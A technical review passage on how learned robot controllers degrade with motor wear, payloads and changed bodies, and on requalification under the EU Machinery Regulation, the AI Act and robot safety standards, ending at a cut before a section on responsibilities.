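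Some of the hardware evidence on failed motors is thin. Gravina and colleagues cut the power to individual joints of Kyon, a 68 kg quadruped, as it walked on flat ground. Small robots often compensate for such a fault with quick steps, which a heavy robot can't manage, so Kyon's policy could also change its stepping frequency. They tested it on uneven ground only in simulation. *Beyond Topology* (2025) describes tests on a Unitree Go2 quadruped with a disabled calf joint. To protect the robot, the researchers ran only two trials per method and reported the one that lasted longer, so the results show that walking is possible but not how often it succeeds.

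A robot arm can succeed less often as its motors heat up within one working session. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, tested a lifting task on an SO-101 desktop arm, with 20 trials per condition. The policy succeeded in every trial with the motors below 45°C, in 75 percent with the shoulder motor above 50°C, and in 70 percent with both the shoulder and wrist motors above 50°C. Testing a cold robot can therefore overstate how well it will work after an hour under load.

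Few experiments have followed one policy as its robot aged. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes stations that test policies around the clock on small WidowX arms. Retesting the same policies after about two months and 200 robot-hours gave similar results, although the stations protect their arms by limiting the effort at each joint, restarting joints that fault and pausing to let the motors cool. Sagar and Senanayake cite a contrary case, in which the developers of OpenVLA-OFT saw a two-armed robot's success drop sharply between training and a retest some weeks later, and attributed the drop to wear in a few joints. Time in service is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a policy still works.

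### Better motor models and wider training

One remedy is to simulate the motors more realistically during training, as the Go1 team did with its motor network. In an early example, *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained a small network on recordings from the quadruped ANYmal. The network predicted each joint's torque from recent position errors and speeds, and it replaced the ideal motor model in the simulator.

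Such a network needs reliable torque measurements, which many robots can't supply, as Miller and colleagues point out. It also models only the motor, so it doesn't account for a heavier torso or an oily floor.

Domain randomization covers more kinds of change, but Dai and colleagues found that a wide range can make a policy too cautious. They trained a second policy with added masses of up to 20 kg and friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.5, which included both of their test conditions. In simulation, the robot crouched deeply and walked on its knees. It stayed stable across the whole range, but Dai and colleagues required upright walking, so they counted every run as a failure. The crouch was a compromise, because one policy had to work for every combination of mass and friction without receiving their values as input.

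A controller trained over a wide range of conditions can still perform worse near the limit of that range. In *TACT-ful* (2026), a simulated humanoid trained to yield to disturbances succeeded in 50 percent of runs with 15 kg on its pelvis, compared with 38 percent for a baseline. At 20 kg, near the limit of its training range, the two succeeded in about 37 and 35 percent of runs, so training it to yield made almost no difference.

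### Adapting during operation

A policy can avoid part of this compromise if it can tell which conditions it is in. Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced a method for this in quadrupeds in 2021, called rapid motor adaptation, or RMA. In simulation, where the true payload, friction and motor strength are known, one network compresses them into a short code, and the policy learns to walk with the code as an extra input. A second network then learns to estimate the code from the robot's recent movements and commands. On the real robot, where the true values are unknown, the policy uses the second network's estimate, which is updated as the robot walks. If a knee keeps moving less than it normally does for the same commands, the estimate shifts towards a heavier load or a weaker motor, and the policy changes the robot's gait.

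This method needs no retraining on the real robot. But the second network was trained only on simulated combinations of load, friction and motor strength, so its estimates for anything outside them are extrapolations. As in system identification, different causes can also produce similar movements.

Direct measurements can remove some of the ambiguity. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), simulated policies that received the condition of each joint as an input did better than policies that had trained on the same random faults without it. On a real robot, something has to supply that information. Sagar and Senanayake use the temperature, current and voltage that most servo motors already report. Their add-on, TeAR, leaves the policy as it is and corrects each command $a$ on its way to the motors:

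$$a' = \text{clip}(\gamma a + \delta,\,-1,\,1)$$

The gain $\gamma$ and the offset $\delta$ depend on the readings, the command and the robot's state. While all readings are normal, the design fixes $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, so commands pass through unchanged. On the hot SO-101, TeAR raised success to 85 percent in both conditions. The increase was two trials out of 20 in one condition and three out of 20 in the other, which could easily be chance.

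TeAR also depends on an assumed relation between the readings and the loss of strength. When Sagar and Senanayake replaced that relation with others in simulation, TeAR raised average success from 25.6 percent without correction to 31.8 percent. Simply inverting the assumed relation gave 30.6 percent, and the uncertainty was too large to be confident in either gain. No correction can exceed the motor's limit, either. At half strength, a command of 0.4 can be raised to 0.8, but a command of 0.7 would need to be raised to 1.4 and stops at 1.

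### Retraining for the changed robot

When the change will last, developers can retrain the policy for it. Dai and colleagues recorded about 30 minutes of motion on the altered robot, using 20 versions of the policy saved at different stages of training. They used the recordings to adjust a neural network that predicts the robot's next state, then trained the policy on the network's predictions without using the robot again. On the robot, the retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the 15 kg load and in all five on the oiled surface.

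They also compared five approaches in simulation. Each figure is the percentage of 100 ten-second segments that the robot completed without failure, averaged over three training runs.

| Approach | 15 kg payload | Friction 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3.3 | 53.7 |
| Wide randomization | 0 | 0 |
| RMA, trained on the wide range | 70.0 | 94.7 |
| System identification, then retraining | 96.0 | 0 |
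| Learned dynamics model, then retraining | 97.3 | 98.7 |

RMA did far better than wide randomization alone, although both covered the same range. It was still more cautious than the retrained policy, and its joints used more power with the payload, averaging about 134 W compared with the retrained policy's 88 W. Its success with the payload also varied a good deal between training runs.

System identification worked well for the payload but failed completely on the slippery floor. The fitted friction coefficient was 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, so the policy trained for a floor with good grip. An operator who relies on a fitted simulator therefore needs to check the fitted values as well as the policy.

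The learned model can fail to predict a fall. When Dai and colleagues trained it on recordings from a single policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy that fell at once. Recordings from many policies reduced this error, but someone has to make them on the altered robot, where the original policy may fall every time. Dai and colleagues leave safer data collection to future work. Their four successes in five trials are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent.

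### Fitting the simulator to Spot

Miller and colleagues fitted a simulator to Spot using its onboard sensors, without taking the robot apart. They pooled the joint angles, joint speeds and policy outputs from whole runs, then compared the distributions from the real and simulated runs. Comparing the runs moment by moment works badly because small errors accumulate and the two soon diverge. Comparing single steps avoids this, but the simulator must then start from the robot's exact state, which the onboard sensors do not fully measure.

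They used two measures. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance by which one would have to move the values of one distribution $P$ to turn it into another, $Q$:

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\kappa}\,\|x-y\|$$

where $\kappa$ ranges over all ways of pairing values from $P$ with values from $Q$. If the simulated knee angles have the same spread as the real ones but are all 2 degrees higher, the distance is 2 degrees. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) applies a function $\phi$ that turns each value into a longer list of features, and compares the averages:

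$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \left\|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\phi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[\phi(y)]\,\right\|$$

With suitable features, it also detects differences in spread and shape.

Pooling discards the order of the readings, so a pure shift in time would leave both scores unchanged. Miller and colleagues handled delay separately by timing the messages to and from the motors and delaying each simulated command by 5 ms.

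The procedure began with a policy trained on default values. Spot ran this policy on four command sequences, five times each. A search algorithm called CMA-ES then searched for better values for eight simulator parameters, two for joint friction and six for the torque the joints can produce at different speeds. In each round, it proposed ten sets of values, the simulator ran the same commands with each set, and the algorithm used the scores to move its next proposals towards the better sets. After 100 rounds, Miller and colleagues trained a new policy with the best values.

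One pass through this procedure raised Spot's top speed from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s and produced a running gait in which all four feet leave the ground. The robot's standard controller, which Boston Dynamics tests and releases separately, reaches 1.6 m/s. Miller and colleagues also changed the reward weights slightly before retraining, so the fit may not account for the whole gain. They did not model the power supply's limits, which is why the real legs still swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones.

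The result shows how much performance can depend on a few motor parameters. The fast policy may handle a worn knee or a weak motor poorly, because Miller and colleagues varied ground friction and body mass in training but not joint friction, damping or torque limits. They did not test it with either fault. The same procedure could help detect such changes if an operator repeated the commands after a repair and checked whether the fitted values had moved, but they did not try this.

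### Sending outcomes instead of actions

Another way to deal with differences between motor controllers is to keep the policy's actions from reaching the real controller. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *SILO* for a robot arm that threads a cable through a row of clips. At each step, the system copies the arm's measured joint angles into a simulator. The policy chooses an action, and the simulator carries it out with the same controller as in training. The real arm then receives the resulting joint angles as its target.

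The arm threaded the cable through one clip in 24 of 24 trials, two clips in 22 of 24 and three in 18 of 24. An earlier system that learned from demonstrations succeeded in 19, 14 and 12. Tao and colleagues took the earlier system's figures from its paper and caution that the two systems rest on different assumptions. SILO, for instance, requires the clips' locations.

A test on a single clip comes closer to isolating the method's effect. SILO succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. The usual approach, in which engineers tune the simulated controller to match the real one, succeeded in 10 of 20, and in none when training included no penalty for touching the table or clips. Even after careful tuning, the simulated and real joints differed by 0.5 degrees on average. The difference between 15 and 10 could be chance, but SILO also succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with a softer simulated controller and 14 of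 20 with a stiffer one, with no retuning of the real arm.

Those tests changed the simulated controller, not the real arm, so they do not show that SILO tolerates wear or an added load. The real controller still has to reach its targets. If an undeclared payload makes the arm sag by more than the size of each step, the arm may never rise to the next position. An error in the encoder's zero position also passes uncorrected into the simulator. Before each step, SILO has to wait for the simulated and real arms to match. This stop-and-start motion suits cable routing but not walking, because a walking robot can't pause mid-stride.

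## What happens when the robot's body changes?

After a robot's body changes, commands that used to bring the hand to an object can leave it several centimetres away. Some changes, such as a longer finger or a recalibrated joint, alter only the geometry, and the policy's inputs and outputs keep the same format. A new arm may need a different number or type of commands, in which case the policy can't run on it without conversion. Damage can also remove movements that the policy relied on.

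### A two-link arm

A simple arm that moves in a plane shows all of these effects. Its upper arm is $\ell_1 = 0.4$ m long and its forearm $\ell_2 = 0.3$ m. With the shoulder at angle $\theta_1$ and the elbow bent by $\theta_2$, the hand is at

$$x = \ell_1\cos\theta_1 + \ell_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = \ell_1\sin\theta_1 + \ell_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

A command of 30 degrees at the shoulder and 60 at the elbow puts the hand at (0.35, 0.50). If a technician fits a gripper 5 cm longer, $\ell_2$ becomes 0.35 m and the same command puts the hand at (0.35, 0.55), 5 cm past the object. The joint sensors still report the commanded angles, so only a camera or a touch sensor can reveal the error.

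This error always points along the forearm. If the policy commands hand positions and the arm's own controller works out the joint angles, entering the new tool length corrects it. A longer upper arm is harder to correct for, because the direction of the error relative to the gripper changes whenever the elbow bends, so the controller needs a new model of the arm. A shoulder sensor that is 2 degrees off after recalibration moves the hand by about 2 cm in this pose, and small errors like this caused most attempts at the precise tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested to fail.

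If the replacement arm has three joints, a policy that outputs two angles can't control it directly. Many combinations of the three angles can put the hand at the same point, so the control system also has to choose one.

If the elbow jams at 60 degrees, the hand can reach only points 0.61 m from the shoulder, so no retraining will let it pick up an object 0.5 m away. A legged robot with a jammed knee has more options because its other legs can carry the load.

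### Sharing actions between arms

Developers try to make policies less dependent on one body by training them on data from many robots. Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration that began in 2023, combined existing datasets from a few dozen types of robot under common conventions. The shared action is often a gripper movement, such as 2 cm forward, which each arm's controller converts into joint angles.

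A shared format does not guarantee the same physical result. In the survey *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out that an instruction to move slightly forward can make one robot press harder on an object than another robot would. The difference may not matter in a simple task, but it can cause slipping or an incomplete insertion. Lee and colleagues found that even two arms of the same model can respond differently. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted more than 10,000 hours of robot recordings to one file format, but still list aligning actions across bodies as an open challenge.

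*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA to predict movements as phrases, such as "move left 5 cm", from the images and the instruction. A program generates the training phrases from recorded movements. Because the VLA's language model was already trained on ordinary text, these phrases are closer to its earlier training data than arbitrary codes for motor commands would be. Half of the phrases use the robot base's axes and half use the gripper's. A smaller network produces continuous commands from the model's internal features, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the model to generate text.

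The robot control model LAP-3B was tested, without new training data, on three single arms it had not been trained on: a YAM, a Kinova, and a Franka with a different gripper and wrist camera. Each arm attempted two tasks 20 times. The tasks included putting an object in a container and putting a towel in a basket. Average success was over 50 percent, about twice that of the best comparison model trained on the same data with a different action format.

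Every released VLA in the comparison scored zero on the new arms. The clearest case is π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, a dataset recorded on Franka arms. It did about as well as LAP-3B on the DROID robot but failed on all three new ones, including the modified Franka. The modified Franka had a different gripper and wrist camera, and other parts of the set-up may have differed too, so the test doesn't isolate the cause of that failure. Most of the other released models also failed on the DROID robot, so their zeros on the new arms are weak evidence about the effect of a new body.

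LAP-3B, a VLA, can do useful work on an unseen arm, but it failed in a large share of trials on fairly simple tasks. For a harder task, hanging a roll of tape on a rack, Zha and colleagues collected 20 demonstrations on the YAM arm and reached about 50 percent task progress. That measure gives credit for partly finished attempts, so the success rate may be lower. They also describe RDT2, a model that works on new arms without new data if the gripper and wrist camera match those used in data collection. An operator who must replace an arm may therefore preserve more of what the policy learned by keeping the old gripper and camera.

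### Editing the robot in the image

A new arm also looks different to the camera. Mirage and RoVi-Aug, two methods from 2024, edit the images to reduce this difference. During operation, Mirage paints the familiar robot over the new one before the policy receives the image. RoVi-Aug edits the training images, replacing the recorded robot with others so that the policy learns to depend less on the robot's appearance. *Cloak* (2026) masks the gripper from the VLA.

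These methods deal only with appearance, and the new robot still has to move safely, hold the object and recover from mistakes. Editing can also hide a geometric error. In the two-link example, software that still assumed the old gripper length would paint the fingertips 5 cm from their real position. The edited image would then agree with the joint readings, so nothing in the policy's inputs would reveal the error.

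### Moving skills between known robots

Fine-tuning is the more established way to adapt a controller to a new body. Google DeepMind trained *Gemini Robotics* (2025) on robot actions from ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, and then fine-tuned it with a small amount of data from other robots. On a two-armed Franka, it averaged 63 percent success across the tasks tested, as good as or slightly better than policies trained for a single task each. The model had not been trained on the Franka before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning data included the tasks it was tested on.

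Its successor, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), controls ALOHA, the two-armed Franka and the Apollo humanoid with one set of weights. The team tested each robot on tasks demonstrated only on another robot. Models trained on a single robot did poorly, while the model trained on all three completed some of these tasks. The model's training method, Motion Transfer, helped less on the humanoid. The team suggests that the method aligns robots less well when their bodies differ so much.

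All three robots were in the training data, so the model transferred a skill to a familiar body rather than a new one. An owner of several robots could save a good deal of data collection this way, but the test gives little information about a robot whose gripper or arm has just changed.

### Describing the body to the policy

Simulators can easily generate new bodies, so experiments on legged robots can be much larger. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) used a program to generate 1,012 humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots with different link sizes, numbers of knees and joint limits. The researchers trained a separate expert policy for each robot by reinforcement learning, then trained one policy to imitate the experts on 817 of the bodies.

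That policy receives a description of each joint, taken from the robot's design file, along with the joint's current readings. In simplified form,

$$z_j = w(d_j)\,f(o_j), \qquad a_j = \mu\Big(g(d_j),\; h\big(o_g,\textstyle\sum_k z_k\big),\; z_j\Big)$$

where $d_j$ describes joint $j$, $o_j$ contains its readings and $o_g$ contains readings for the whole robot. The functions $w$, $f$, $g$, $h$ and $\mu$ are learned. The policy adds the information from all joints together, then uses each joint's description again to choose that joint's command $a_j$. The same network can therefore control robots with different numbers of joints.

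Training on more bodies improved results on unseen ones, and the variety of bodies mattered more than the amount of data. Within a class such as humanoids, training on all the available bodies instead of 5 percent of them could double the reward, while adding more recordings from the initial 5 percent soon stopped helping. The gains from adding bodies levelled off at about 100 for quadrupeds and six-legged robots, but continued for humanoids.

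The final policy also controlled two real robots that were not in its training set, without any new movement data. A Unitree Go2 quadruped walked steadily on grass, cobblestones and gravel. A Unitree H1 humanoid walked on a flat laboratory floor, though the policy transferred less well to it. The training set contained bodies with similar joint layouts. Within each class, mass distribution, joint damping and motor type did not vary. The result is therefore evidence of transfer to new combinations of familiar designs.

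A policy of this kind depends on an accurate description of the robot. If a technician fits longer legs and nobody updates the design file, the policy still receives the old lengths. When the researchers restricted the movement of one of the Go2's rear knees, a change the policy could account for, the robot walked with a stable limp. The severity of the restriction is unclear because they describe it in one place as a cut of 20 percent and in another as a cut to 20 percent of the normal range.

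### Inferring the body from its movements

A policy that infers its robot's body from recent movement doesn't need an accurate description of that body and can respond to damage. Rapid motor adaptation infers changes in load and friction this way, but usually from less than a second of history. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) gave a policy a much longer memory, which can span about 18 seconds at 50 control steps a second. The policy trained on about 100,000 randomly generated two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that varied widely in mass, joint limits and other properties.

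During training, the memory persists when the robot falls and starts again. The algorithm maximises reward over the whole series of attempts, so a fall can be worthwhile if it reveals how the robot responds. The policy outputs a target for every joint in a large standard set, and each robot uses only the targets for joints it has, so someone still has to match a new robot's joints to that set.

Liu and colleagues tested the policy on ten commercial and research robots that it had not been trained on, each in 1,000 simulated environments. Scores measure how far the robot moved towards a random goal, and the best possible score is 1. The table includes three of the robots.

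| Policy | TRON1 | GR1 | Spot | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Body description, short memory | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Trained on that robot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

LocoFormer scored only 0.03 lower on average than policies trained for each robot. The gap was larger on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, but most of it disappeared after five seconds of practice. The policy that was given a description of the robot's body did much worse on TRON1. That policy also had a far shorter memory, so the comparison does not show that body descriptions are useless.

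Liu and colleagues used the same policy to control four unseen Unitree robots in the real world, and damaged or altered some of them. When they locked a Go2's knee, it tipped forward, shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two to three seconds. When they removed a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot until the policy switched to the large thigh swings it needed. This took 7 to 8 seconds according to the paper's main text, but tens of seconds according to a caption. Neither fault was part of training.

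These demonstrations have no trial counts, so they give no success rate for either repair of the gait. A robot that learns across attempts may also fall before it adapts. When the researchers ran one robot on two legs without ankle motors, it fell on the first attempt and walked steadily only on the third. Repeated falls may be acceptable for a small robot on a soft floor, but a heavy humanoid could break itself or injure somebody.

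### Can one model control any robot?

Liu and colleagues' measurements support the claim that one policy, LocoFormer, can walk or roll on many robots it was not trained on, with two or four legs or wheels. They describe it more broadly, as able to control any kind of robot body, but they did not test arms, and the ten simulated robots belong to the same broad classes as the training bodies.

The evidence supports the claim much less well for arms. LAP-3B has the strongest result without new data, succeeding a little over half the time on three arms. Much of the difference probably comes from training data. A simulator can generate 100,000 walking bodies, whereas real manipulation data come from a few dozen types of robot. Manipulation also depends on contact with objects, and a new fingertip can change the grip even if the arm moves correctly.

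The amount of work needed to reach a success rate also matters. In their survey, Domae and colleagues found that adapting OpenVLA used 10 to 150 demonstrations, while adapting RoboCat, another multi-robot model, used 100 to 1,000 examples. Track2Act, which predicts how points on an object should move, used 400 recordings made by a person controlling the Spot robot. Domae and colleagues propose plotting success against this work, so that a buyer can tell a model that needs ten demonstrations from one that needs hundreds.

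Domae and colleagues also looked for records of human help, which success rates leave out. For seven of the nine groups of systems they examined, they found no count of safety stops, interventions and recoveries. A model that succeeds with an engineer beside it may need much more work before it can run unattended.

### Why a new starting pose is a weaker test

Starting the same arm in an unusual pose is an easier test than giving the controller a new body, though benchmarks often label it a robot change. The two-link formula can be written as $p = f_\ell(\theta)$, where $p$ is the hand's position, $\theta$ the joint angles and $\ell$ the link lengths. A new starting pose changes $\theta$ only at the beginning of the trial, whereas a longer link changes $f_\ell$ itself, so every later command has a different effect from the one it had in training.

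A policy can pass the starting-pose test by first moving the arm back to a familiar position, after which the gripper, motors and cameras behave as they did before. A robot with a new forearm has no such position to return to, so a pass doesn't show that the policy can control it. A policy that fails the test, though, is unlikely to cope with a different arm, because it can't cope with a different pose of its own.

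A high success rate from new starting poses does not assure success on a new arm. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports LIBERO-Plus results in which π0.5 succeeds in 77.5 percent of trials from new starting poses and X-VLA, a model designed to work across robots, succeeds in 89.7 percent. Released versions of both scored zero on the unseen real arms in Zha and colleagues' tests. The drop does not measure the effect of the body alone, because the versions had different fine-tuning and the LIBERO-Plus trials were simulated.

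The score can also depend heavily on how a model was prepared for the benchmark. For new starting poses, the same table lists π0 at 6.0 percent and, in a rerun, at 40.8 percent.

### Actions in a local frame

Changing the axes in which the policy expresses actions can also make them easier to reuse. For example, a gripper opens a drawer by pulling straight back from the drawer's front. The direction of that pull in fixed room coordinates depends on which way the drawer faces, but it stays the same in coordinates that turn with the drawer.

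*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into a VLA component called MCF-Proto. At each step, the policy predicts a rotation from what it observes, then forms the movement in the rotated axes by blending a small set of learned patterns. It then rotates the movement back to the fixed axes, much as CamVLA does with movements seen from the camera.

The demonstrations contain no labels for the right axes. The model learns them because they make similar movements easier to represent with the same few patterns.

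On LIBERO-Plus, MCF-Proto succeeded in 66.0 percent of trials from new starting poses, compared with 37.2 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. Under camera changes, the success rates were 69.7 and 59.7 percent. But MCF-Proto also did better under new lighting, with 98.3 percent compared with 85.8 percent. A change of axes does not obviously explain that difference, so other features of the model or its training may account for part of the gain.

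Yang and colleagues tested the components separately only on standard LIBERO, without disturbances. Success rose from 93.8 percent to 94.7 percent with the local frame alone, 94.4 percent with the learned patterns alone, and 96.9 percent with both. On a real OpenArm robot, the complete model moved a block between bowls in 64 percent of trials, compared with 40 percent for π0.5.

None of these tests used a new body. A local frame may help when a robot's base is remounted at a different angle, because the policy can learn to express the same movement relative to the task. But rotating the frame can't correct for a change in length, so if the gripper is 5 cm longer than in training, the fingertips will still end up 5 cm too far along.

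## Which changes call for requalification, and who is responsible for it?

"Requalification" is an engineering term with no single legal definition. It means fully or partly retesting a controller after the robot has left the configuration in which the controller passed its tests. European machinery law instead uses the term "substantial modification", which overlaps only partly with requalification. For example, a gripper that is 5 cm longer can make a policy miss its target without changing anyone's legal duties, while a faster conveyor that needs a new light curtain may create legal duties even if the policy works as well as before.

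### What the record has to contain

An operator can tell that a robot has left its qualified configuration only if someone recorded it. For a learned controller, the record has to cover more than the parts list maintenance staff usually keep.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Position and angle, lens, exposure and colour settings, firmware, image delay | Reconnecting a camera can reset its settings |
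| Calibration | Joint zero positions, the measured position of each camera relative to the arm, the date | A false joint zero can ruin precise tasks |
| Arm | Model and serial number | Two arms of the same model can respond differently |
| Joint control | Stiffness, damping, torque limits, motor firmware | These determine how far a joint sags under load |
| Payload | Heaviest load tested and its centre of mass | An off-centre load can make a walking robot drift |
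| Gripper | Part number, length, mass, finger material | These affect both reach and grip |
| Policy | Version of the weights, and of the code that prepares images and converts outputs | Even light image compression can lower success |
| Operating conditions | Lighting, floor, objects, motor temperature | A pass with cold motors may not hold for hot ones |

Numerical items also need a tolerance, or every tiny difference would count as a change. The tolerance has to come from tests of the policy, for example trials with the camera turned 2 degrees each way. A mechanical drawing shows how accurately the bracket holds the camera, but not how much misalignment the policy can tolerate.

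The European Union will soon require part of this record. Under its Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. It must also support a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. These duties would cover a new model version or a changed camera setting, but a software log does not show when someone has knocked a camera out of position.

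### Impact analysis

Once a change is known, impact analysis identifies the earlier test results that depended on the changed item. Let $D(r)$ be the set of recorded items on which test result $r$ depended, and $C$ the set of items that have moved outside their tolerance. The results that no longer count are

$$A = \{\, r : D(r) \cap C \neq \varnothing \,\}$$

The method works only if both sets are complete, and it is easy to leave items out of $C$. A technician who replaces a gripper may also change the payload, the centre of mass and the angle of a wrist camera bolted to the same flange.

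Learned controllers make $D(r)$ large. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace which functions use a sensor and retest only those. In a neural network that turns images directly into movements, any input can affect any output, so nobody can show that a new camera affects grasping but not placing. Every result that involved the policy therefore depends on every sensor the policy uses. Impact analysis saves work mainly on the parts of the robot that operate independently of the policy, such as the emergency stop.

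### A replaced wrist camera

Suppose an arm picks parts from a bin and puts them in a fixture. Its policy uses a scene camera and a wrist camera, and a separate safety controller limits the arm's speed and stops it when somebody breaks a light beam. The wrist camera fails, and a technician replaces it with another of the same model.

The technician files a change notice with the old and new serial numbers, the firmware versions, the mounting position and the time. The notice shows newer firmware and a camera 15 g heavier because of a different cable. An engineer compares this with the record and adds three unknowns that are not in the notice and must be measured, which are the new camera's angle, exact lens geometry and colour settings. At a distance of 20 cm, a 1-degree error in the angle shifts the view by about 3.5 mm. That hardly matters for picking up a mug, but it could make a close-fitting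 insertion fail.

The engineer then goes through the earlier results.

| Earlier result | Did it depend on the wrist camera? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop and speed limit | No, separate sensors and wiring | Keep, after a quick function check |
| Joint zero positions | No | Keep |
| Stopping distance at full payload | Only through the camera's weight | Keep, since 15 g is within tolerance |
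| Camera-to-gripper calibration | Yes | Repeat |
| Image delay, brightness and colour | Yes | Measure and compare with the record |
| Success rate in normal conditions | Yes | Repeat the trials |
| Success rate in low light and with full bins | Yes | Repeat, hardest conditions first |
| Alarm threshold of the runtime monitor | Yes, the monitor uses wrist images | Set again from new images |
| Fallback routine that withdraws the arm | No, it uses only joint angles | Keep |

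The measurements come first because they are quick. If calibration shows that the camera is 3 degrees out of line, the technician should remount it before anyone runs a day of trials. The trials are still necessary after a perfect calibration, because the firmware may have changed the image in ways the measurements don't detect, and some policies depend heavily on the wrist view.

If the robot passes, the engineer enters the new camera in the record. If it fails and the developers retrain the policy, the new weights are another change and need their own notice. They affect every result that involved the policy, including results on tasks the retraining was not meant to alter.

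### When European law treats a change as a new machine

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force, which has no definition of substantial modification. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine already on the market or in service counts as substantial only if it meets several conditions together:

- Somebody makes it "by physical or digital means", so a software update can qualify.
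- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The hazard or risk requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Replacing the wrist camera almost certainly falls outside this definition, because the manual probably provides for it, the safety controller works without the camera, and nobody needs to add a guard. An operator would probably be making a substantial modification by installing a policy that moves the arm much faster than the manufacturer intended, if the higher speed required connecting a new person-detecting scanner to the safety controller. Fitting a mobile robot with a heavy tool that makes it liable to tip over might also be a substantial modification, if the manufacturer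 had not planned for it.

Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine. They must assess the risks, prepare the technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment and declare on their sole responsibility that the machine complies. Private users who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that *might* affect its compliance. A distributor that loads its own fine-tuned policy onto robots before selling them should therefore check carefully whether it has become their manufacturer.

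For most machines, the manufacturer can carry out the assessment internally. For machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions, such as a network that detects people and stops the arm, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards foreseeable from the system's intended evolution. Control systems must prevent changes to settings or rules that could cause a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning.

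The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a policy whose weights keep changing in service. It is less clear whether the term also covers a network with fixed weights, or a controller such as LocoFormer, which changes its behaviour through memory while its weights stay the same. For an ordinary picking policy the question matters little in practice, because the stricter procedure applies only to safety functions.

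### The AI Act and machinery

The EU's AI Act originally covered high-risk AI in machinery directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. Most of the Act's requirements will apply to machinery through the Machinery Regulation instead. The European Commission must add them to that Regulation's safety requirements through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus does not change the definition of substantial modification.

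EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French occupational-risk body, notes that a manufacturer should no longer need two separate conformity assessments. It adds that the practical effect depends on delegated acts the Commission has yet to adopt. Those acts must reflect, among other things, the AI Act's articles on quality management and monitoring after sale. The quality management article already calls for procedures to manage modifications, so makers of high-risk systems may eventually have to keep something close to a qualified-configuration record.

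Whether this applies to an ordinary policy depends on the meaning of "safety component". Under the Digital Omnibus, a system intended solely for automation or better performance does not perform a safety function, and the provider determines the intended purpose. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. There is a good case that a policy for a picking robot behind a fence, under a separate speed limit, falls outside both parts of the definition, but the case is much weaker for a policy that keeps a 70 kg humanoid upright next to workers.

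### Standards for robots and for AI in safety functions

Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one the EU has formally listed is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its integration into a working application, including the gripper, the surrounding cell and later maintenance. The standard is meant to protect people and sets requirements such as those for stopping, speed and contact force, so an arm that stays within those limits can comply even if it keeps missing its target.

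Cutting the power to a walking robot can make it fall, a problem that fixed arms do not have. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is a draft standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced. It covers only industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a later Part 2 will cover integration. In June 2026 the draft was at the committee consultation stage. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, gave a publication target of about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea (2026).

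ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is also unfinished. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. According to the project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system. An earlier technical report with the same title, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), describes methods for both. The camera example uses a conventional safety function, which greatly simplifies requalification because the evidence for the safety controller remains valid when the policy changes.

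### Who does what

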